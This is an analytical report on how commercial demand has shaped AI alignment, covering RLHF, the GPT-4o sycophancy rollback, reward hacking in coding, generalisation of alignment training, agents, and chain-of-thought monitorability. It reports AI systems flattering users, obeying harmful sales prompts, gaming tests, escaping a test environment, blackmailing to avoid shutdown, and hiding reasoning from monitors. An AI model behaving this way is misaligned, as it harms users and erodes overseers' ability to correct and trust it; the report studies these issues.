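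Christiano expected any simple way of aligning powerful AI to involve people judging what it does. Many researchers at the time thought human judgement was too slow and expensive to train with, but an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human judgements suggested otherwise.

OpenAI turned the method into a product with its InstructGPT models in 2022. They were versions of GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text but often ignored what the user had asked for. The training had three steps:

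1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people will like an answer.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

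If the reward model gives answer A a score of rA and answer B a score of rB, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the contractors' choices. It can then score far more answers than people could ever read.

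OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On some tasks, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for paying customers in January 2022. That November, it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

### Was RLHF good for safety?

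Some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe came to think that RLHF had done more harm than good. They argued that it made language models saleable sooner, which attracted investment and sped up the race to develop AI. One critic compared the effect of ChatGPT to about $10 billion of extra investment in more capable AI and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Critics also feared that RLHF hides faults instead of removing them, since it teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to its raters.

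Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so companies could have built a popular chatbot without it. He also argued that somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He made what he called a wild guess that his work had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He also thought researchers would learn more about the hard problems of alignment by first building the simple solution and seeing where it failed.

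The critic replied that Anthropic was the only other company pursuing more capable models that had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT came out. That would be a good argument against the claim that "somebody would have done it anyway", but DeepMind had published work on a chatbot trained with RLHF two months before ChatGPT. RLHF may well have made commercial chatbots arrive sooner, though probably not by many years.

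Christiano answered the concern about hidden faults by saying that developers can still train a model without RLHF and study that model. He is right about developers, but outsiders usually get only the finished product.

Whoever is right, safety researchers' work on human feedback changed the market before commercial demand influenced their research. Human feedback then became the largest topic in the leading companies' safety papers, as one would expect, since the method was already improving their products.

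### When approval and benefit differ

RLHF trains a model to do what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping the object.

Those evaluators were mistaken about what they saw, but people can also see exactly what they are getting and like it even though it is bad for them. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.

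A mild taste for flattery can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and with the usual form of this penalty, training pushes the model towards

odds of flattery after = odds before × e^(score lead ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies, which is odds of 1 to 4, and 62% of people prefer a flattering reply, which is a score lead of about 0.5. If β is 0.25, the odds rise about 7.4 times and the model ends up flattering in 65% of replies. If β is 0.1, it flatters in 97%. Yet 38% of people preferred the candid reply all along.

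### The GPT-4o update

InstructGPT's raters were contractors who followed written instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ordinary users more direct influence over how it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

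Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 on the buttons, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.66. If that weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

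*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in a trial were more likely to come back every day to the version of ChatGPT being tested. By then, the rate of return visits had become an important measure inside the company. Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022.

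OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained that the model gave absurd praise. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

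This correction was quick but incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, as Altman had already admitted of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they are a reason to treat flattery as more than an annoyance.

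Commercial pressure soon returned. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a December memo in which Altman asked for "better use of user signals". The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, writes that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the last stage of training. That claim is second-hand, but it is consistent with the two memos.

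### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

The trial users' reaction suggests that customers reward flattery, and so do several experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return.

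The alternative in these experiments was a chatbot that disapproved of what the user had done, so some participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral option. They had 500 people chat briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

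Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more understood by their chatbot than those who talked to the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), the kind of downside that a thumbs-up button can't record.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

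The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. But it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because its replies contained useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart. The more flattering version had no clear effect in either direction.

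People also liked the more flattering version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last result could easily be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's side, but flattery showed no significant trend after 2024.

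These results are consistent with each other if people want a certain amount of flattery and companies already supply about that much. Demand would then keep models more flattering than is good for some users without making the models more flattering every year. However, the comparison of 102 models used only first replies to questions about economic choices. It could miss a model that becomes more flattering over weeks of personal conversation, and OpenAI has found that memory of earlier chats sometimes makes flattery worse.

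### Models with instructions to sell

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can also write commercial goals into the system prompt. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models behaved when those goals conflicted with a user's safety. They wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products that earned the seller most could also do the most harm. They ran each scenario with five sets of instructions, from neutral ones to an extreme set in which only revenue mattered and the model was to leave out warnings that might deter a buyer.

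One AI model played the customer and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for harmful obedience. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. With the extreme instructions, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro assured a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe. The models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater.

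GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated Claude models higher, by similar margins, when Petrova and Burden had them score a set of related conversations. Human raters agreed closely with Claude's scores too. These results reduce the suspicion that Claude got the best score because it was the judge.

The rates of 17% to 41% apply only to instructions that few honest shops would write. Some failures did not come from commercial pressure. In one published conversation, a model with neutral instructions to put customers' safety first helped a 19-year-old plan how to deceive their parents about a trip to Syria.

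The experiment is good evidence that a business can get many models to act against their users' interests. In one sense these models were well aligned, since they did what the business asked, even though this harmed users. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the direction of research. All eight developers operate in the same competitive industry, yet their models' failure rates ranged from 0% to 41%, so commercial pressure alone doesn't determine the result. The experiment also can't show whether the companies with poor results had tried and failed to prevent this behaviour or had never looked for it.

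### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers can train models on some tasks without human approval. A computer can often check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program runs correctly, and the result can serve as the reward. Companies have relied heavily on this kind of training since about 2024, and it has helped make coding one of the most successful uses of AI.

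Flattery doesn't help here, because praising the user won't make a faulty program pass the tests. If the tests cover everything the customer needs, the best way to pass them is to do the work properly, but tests rarely cover everything. For example, if a program should calculate the tax on any price but the tests try only three prices, a program that just stores those three answers will pass, even though it can't calculate the tax on any other price.

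Whether training encourages this kind of cheating depends on how often it succeeds compared with honest work. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 60% of the time and cheating passes 95% of the time, training will favour cheating. If the developer catches a share d of the cheats and gives them no reward, cheating is rewarded 0.95 × (1 − d) of the time, which is less often than honest work once d is above about 37%.

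In 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make programs quit before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass. Later that year researchers at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tasks could make a model misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. They could prevent most of the other misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so that it didn't learn to associate cheating with harm.

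Customers' interests give sellers more reason to stop AI models from cheating at code than from flattering users, because buyers usually find out if a program doesn't work. That reason is weaker for faults that buyers may never notice, such as a security hole that exposes other people's data.

Tasks that can be checked quickly may also draw effort away from questions that take longer to answer, much as drug companies favoured cancer trials that finished early. A computer can check a program in seconds, but it takes much longer to judge marriage advice or a plan for controlling AI systems more capable than today's. This has plausibly made models improve faster at coding than at giving wise advice, though good advice is hard to measure, which would slow progress even without customers.

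### How easily can companies change course?

OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, so the update was not a case of lock-in. Its release was close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call a remediable error, since testers had noticed that something was wrong and an earlier version was available. OpenAI also corrected it quickly, as they would expect. The milder flattery in the March version lasted until August because it came in the same model as improvements that OpenAI wanted to keep. Until the company had trained a better model, withdrawing this one would have meant losing those improvements.

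Users' attachment was another obstacle. Fans of GPT-4o had already saved it once before OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. At the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). They were upset, but they were far too few to make OpenAI keep the model.

The pressure to please users is more persistent, but it isn't path dependence, because it comes from what companies earn money for today rather than from the order of past events. If OpenAI stopped judging ChatGPT by how many people return each day, it could train the next version differently. If it came to depend on advertising, as Hitzig feared, the pressure would probably grow.

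The practice most likely to be locked in is training a large network first and correcting its behaviour with rewards afterwards. The whole industry now has staff, software and contractors for this. But companies can use the same resources to reward candour as easily as flattery, and Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that training can make a model resist harmful commercial instructions. A company can change a reward signal between model versions much more easily than it can change the network's design, which developers must choose before training begins.

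## Whether the market favours AI designs that are harder to align

One AI design can be harder to align than another in several ways. It may be harder to inspect, so people can't tell why it did something. It may be harder to instruct, because people have no good way of telling it what they want. It may be harder to correct, if training that removes a fault in one situation leaves it in place elsewhere. Or it may be harder to prove safe, which matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. A design can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. For example, anyone with the source code can inspect a 1990s chess program line by line, but no one can instruct it to do anything except play chess.

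Companies had a commercial reason for each of the four design choices below. Showing that any of them is lock-in would also require evidence that an equally capable alternative design existed and that switching to it is getting more expensive.

### Language models and game-playing agents

In the mid-2010s many researchers expected powerful AI to come from agents that learned by playing games. Such an agent tries different actions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the ones that raised its score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself.

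Agents trained to maximise a score worried safety researchers because they learned what people wanted only from the score, and nobody could explain the goal to them in words. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of trying to win, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

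Language models were a much better business than Go-playing systems, which have few customers. A system that handles text can be useful to almost any office, and the text to train it on already existed.

The AI design that was easier to sell also seems to have been easier to instruct, so the market may have favoured the safer design, though only by luck. A language model learns from human writing what people usually mean by their words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) add in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that one might hope such models are easier to understand than other kinds of AI, because they work through human language. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

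The reply is that companies have since returned to the old method of training AI to raise a score. They now train language models further on problems with checkable answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier training shaped models almost entirely through data that people had written or judged, which is no longer true when only the right answer counts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about AI risk, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI has also described an internal model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it asked the developers to leave its outputs out of training.

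These examples show that some of the old problems have returned, but in a system that can already follow instructions, whereas AlphaZero could not process language and so could not have been asked to stop.

No rival design was equally capable in this case. Game-playing agents could not write a letter or repair a program, and nobody knows whether they would have learned to with the same funding. Companies could still add less reinforcement learning to their next models, but this becomes more expensive as they sell more products that depend on it, such as coding agents.

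### How well alignment training carries over

If reinforcement learning were undoing the advantages of language models, the effects of alignment training should fade as reinforcement learning continues. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied fictional dilemmas in which the company's Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

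They considered whether the alignment training had encouraged such behaviour by mistake, whether training for other abilities had done so, or whether the alignment training had gaps. They now think gaps were largely responsible. Claude 4's alignment training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that can take actions. Where the training gave no guidance, the model apparently followed patterns from the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made before reinforcement learning also lasted through it, which is evidence against the view that this kind of training brings the old problems back by itself.

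Anthropic's safety training had not kept up with its product as the company turned a chatbot into an agent that could work for customers.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fill the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice, averaged over three dilemmas.

| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
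| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Examples of good advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. Its examples look quite unlike the test, because the user has the problem and the AI only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit. Training on imitations of the test was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

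Other work at Anthropic suggests that the order of training matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used in their search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But tests already existed for all ten faults, and faults without tests would be harder to fix.

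Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that, outside the laboratory, Claude and other AI systems had attacked the computers of real people and organisations, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

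Both accounts can be true. Kutasov and colleagues refined their methods until some worked on the behaviour they were measuring, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. Developers have found training that carries over, but can't yet reliably predict which training will, or how far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings.

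Current models are therefore only partly correctable. It is unclear whether they are less correctable than alternative designs, because nobody has run the same tests on an alternative of similar ability.

### Opaque networks and safety by design

Large neural networks appeal to companies because one network can serve customers in every industry. But nobody writes the rules such a network follows, so engineers can't prove much about what it will do. Supporters of safety by design want to build systems that come with a proof of how they will behave.

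*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. In its approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will avoid them. For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin changes blood sugar, and the specification would set the lowest safe level. The verifier would check a proof that no dose the AI could choose would take the patient below that level.

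The proof applies to the real patient only if the world model is right. Suppose the proof puts the chance of harm at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something important. Nobody should be more than about 99% confident that the patient is safe. Doctors have studied insulin for a century, so the world model for an insulin pump could be very good. But nobody knows how to write a complete world model for a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone, or even how to define harm precisely enough for a proof.

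In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. To keep it from developing goals, they suggest a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or restricting the system to hypothetical questions. They foresee it helping human scientists, checking AI agents' actions, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. Checking agents would suit the market best, because a company could keep selling its agent and add a system that blocks any action too likely to cause harm.

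Most of the dedicated money for these ideas has come from outside the market. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body, committed £59 million to a programme based on guaranteed safe AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to develop the Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. That $30 million is about 2% of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2021. By late 2026, neither effort had produced a general-purpose system that could compete with the leading companies' models.

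So this isn't a remediable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, since nobody has passed over a safe design that was known to work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that provably safe systems could plausibly stay competitive, but that is a forecast. Cowan's model, in which nobody pays for the trials, fits the facts better, because much of the benefit of a provably safe system would go to people who didn't buy it. Companies may also doubt that such a system would work, and the funding figures are consistent with either explanation.

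Switching away from neural networks is getting more expensive as the industry trains more engineers and buys more chips for them. But one major obstacle, the time experts need to write formal proofs, may be shrinking because AI models have become extremely good at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Opaque networks could therefore do much of the work of building and checking their own replacements, though not of deciding what counts as harm.

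Another possibility is to keep the large networks and learn to understand them. Research on this has become less ambitious. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards work that should help within about 18 months. The reasons Lindsey gives are about safety, including the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, although the change also looks like the narrowing that commercial incentives would produce.

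### Agents that act and tools that advise

In this debate, a tool is an AI that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an agent takes the actions itself. Some people hoped that companies would get most of the value of AI from tools and could avoid the risks of agents.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this would not last, because agents would be both more useful and more intelligent. They would be more useful largely because they would be faster. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the AI needs five seconds for each, and a person needs a minute to approve each one. An agent that acts without approval finishes in just over eight minutes. A tool that waits for approval takes about an hour and 50 minutes and occupies an employee for most of that time. Agents would be more intelligent because they can choose what to look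 up, which experiments to run and where to spend their computing time, so they learn more than a system that waits for people to give it information.

One objection is that most software has stayed passive. Spreadsheets, for example, still don't decide for themselves what to calculate. Another is that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting text that people have already written, which involves no action. The second objection has held up fairly well, since the leading agents still have a text predictor at their core, but companies have turned predictors into agents anyway. OpenAI advertises Astra's skill at operating computers and browsing the web alongside its skill at science, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?* attributes the industry's move toward agents to business sense and user demand.

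Agents are harder to correct because they may do harm before anyone notices the mistake. If a chatbot suggests deleting the wrong database, somebody has time to object, but an agent with the right password may delete it immediately. The attacks on real computer systems that Lindsey mentions would also have been much less likely if a person had needed to carry out every step. Human approval protects people less than it appears to, though, because an employee who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

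Agents don't necessarily become more dangerous as they improve. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Customers have good reason to want agents that follow restrictions, since one that ignores them may damage the customer's own systems first.

A company can offer a less risky alternative to an agent by selling the same model without permission to act. This version would give equally good advice but do much less of the customer's work, so buyers would not regard it as equal. Of the four cases, agents are therefore the clearest example of demand favouring the riskier option. The customer saves labour, but third parties bear part of the risk.

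Taking away an agent's permissions is technically easy and will probably remain so. But it is becoming more expensive, because businesses are reorganising their work around agents and may no longer employ the people who used to do it. Removing permissions also might not fully restore the old kind of tool. If training for effectiveness makes a model more driven, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues, some of that drive could show up in its advice.

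### Readable and latent reasoning

Language models write out their reasoning because information passes through a transformer's layers in only one direction, so a result from the last layers can get back to the first only as written text. Korbak and colleagues compare this text to working memory. If a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of an argument, an argument of 1,000 steps needs ten passes through the network, and any result carried from one pass to the next has to be in the text.

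A transformer therefore has to write out some of its reasoning to solve hard enough problems. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. On easier problems, the model may write out its reasoning without needing to, which gives much weaker protection. Even on hard problems, the text may leave out important parts of the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues called this a "fragile" opportunity and described several ways in which companies could lose it. Most have a commercial motive:

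- **More reinforcement learning:** if training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning can drift away from ordinary English.
- **Direct training of the reasoning:** a company might reward shorter reasoning to save money. If customers can see the reasoning, it might also train the model to avoid anything offensive, for legal or reputational reasons. Either could make the text a less faithful record.
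- **Side effects of other training:** the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too.
- **New architectures:** a model that can reason at length in its internal numbers might not need to write anything.

Reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only what the model does, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The paper behind that finding, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that raises the alarm every time scores zero because it clears no innocent behaviour.

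Latent reasoning could make models cheaper to run. It could also make them faster, as Chivers (2026) explains in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*. Recurrent depth, the technique OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, sends information through the same layers more than once before the model writes each token. Two passes through 100 layers allow 200 steps of reasoning instead of 100, without a larger network. Each token then needs about twice as much computing power, so the technique saves money only if the model writes less than half as much. If it writes 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the total cost falls by 20%.

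Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka questions whether such loops have anything to do with hiding a model's reasoning, and the depth that Pachocki gave for Astra suggests that it still writes out a lot of its reasoning. Even so, Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's own tests found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its reasoning.

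Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper. That paper asked companies to weigh any loss of readable reasoning against other considerations and to report it, but not to reject every design that made reasoning harder to read. OpenAI did publish the unfavourable result and said it would deploy Astra with extra monitoring. It also calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research. In April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released many of the company's tests for other developers to use.

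A change of architecture may not be the main threat. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as the base model (the network before any later training) gets better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture added to the effect. Text prediction is usually measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its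 own figures.

Companies have been lowering perplexity for years because it makes models better at almost everything customers pay for. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make reasoning less readable even without anyone deliberately adopting a latent design. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

Researchers have two partial remedies. One is to train models to keep their reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this worked in several settings, including on models whose reasoning had already become harder to monitor, but it leaves open whether the gains would last through further training. The other is to translate a model's internal numbers into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained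 one copy of a model to describe its internal state in a short text and another to reconstruct the state from that text alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must contain real information about the state. The method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that people can trust.

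Of the four cases, readable reasoning is the only one where a safer alternative of roughly equal ability exists and the kind of added expense is known. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a developer can often replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, does about as well and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power for each answer. Choosing the less readable model could therefore be a remediable error, if the extra safety is worth more to society than the extra computing power. Nobody seems to have estimated whether it is, and businesses that already complain about their AI bills are unlikely to choose to pay more.

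Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Taken literally, this would rule out better base models as well as looped models. Korbak and colleagues were more cautious about firm commitments, because some kinds of training that make reasoning harder to monitor might also make a model safer.

For now, a company can return to a more readable design fairly easily, because it trains new models often and can choose a different design each time. Returning will be harder if looped models prove much cheaper to run and customers get used to the lower price. It will also be harder if base models keep improving at reasoning without writing it out, because a company that wanted readable reasoning back would have to give up some of the ability its customers were paying for.

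## How historians judge what would have happened otherwise

Anyone who claims that commercial demand made AI harder to align is comparing what happened with a history that nobody can observe. Historians face the same difficulty with wars and revolutions, and some think it is a mistake to discuss histories that never happened.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, explains why historians can hardly avoid counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Saying that X caused Y implies that Y would probably have been different if X had been different. For example, a historian who says that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War implies that there would probably have been no war if the assassin had missed.

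The one exception is the claim that X was enough to bring about Y, which implies nothing about what would have happened without X, because something else might have brought about Y. For example, commercial demand may have been enough to make companies favour models that are cheap to run, but governments or scientists might have favoured them too.

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". In Levy's summary, Carr objected that people choose the turning point arbitrarily, guess at what follows, and arrive at the history they wanted. According to Sunstein's *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, similarly objects that there is little or no evidence to which historians could apply their usual rules, and that long-range speculation skips too many steps. Evans also says historians prefer to find so many causes for an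 event that it would have happened even without one of them.

That last point is itself a counterfactual, and Sunstein shows that Evans uses others. When another historian argued that Germany would have had more modest aims if Britain had stayed neutral in 1914, Evans replied that it would not have scaled them back. Evans has a good case against careless counterfactuals, but he still needs to use counterfactuals, as does anyone who argues about how the market has affected AI.

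### Rules for a good counterfactual

The sociologist Max Weber described the basic method early in the twentieth century. The historian imagines that one cause was absent, then uses general knowledge of how people and societies behave to judge whether the result would have been different.

Weber took two examples from the historian Eduard Meyer. Meyer thought the battle of Marathon in 490 BC mattered a great deal because a Persian victory could have put Greece under religious rule. Persia governed other peoples through their religions, and Greece already had oracles and mystery cults that Persia could have used. Meyer thought the two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 mattered much less, because the city was so tense that any accident would have started the fighting.

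In 1996 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, proposed six tests for a counterfactual. Levy adopts them with some changes. The AI examples are this report's own.

1. **Clarity.** It must be clear what changes and what follows. "Without capitalism, AI would be safe" fails. "If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022, companies would have published less research on human feedback by 2024" passes.
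2. **Logical consistency.** The other assumptions must fit with the change and with each other. One can't remove all the money from AI and keep the large models that the money paid for.
3. **Historical consistency.** The change should alter as little of the record as possible. Levy calls this the minimal-rewrite rule.
4. **Theoretical consistency.** A well-established theory should connect the change to its result.
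5. **Statistical consistency.** The result should fit known statistical patterns, such as the response of drug research to market size.
6. **Projectability.** The same reasoning should predict something that people can check in the real world.

Levy adds that a counterfactual should cover a short period, because errors build up. A story with five steps, each 80% likely, has about a 33% chance of being entirely right.

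History can also return to its old course even if one event is removed. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often given as a cause of the wider war in Vietnam, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if this attack had not happened, a similar one soon would have.

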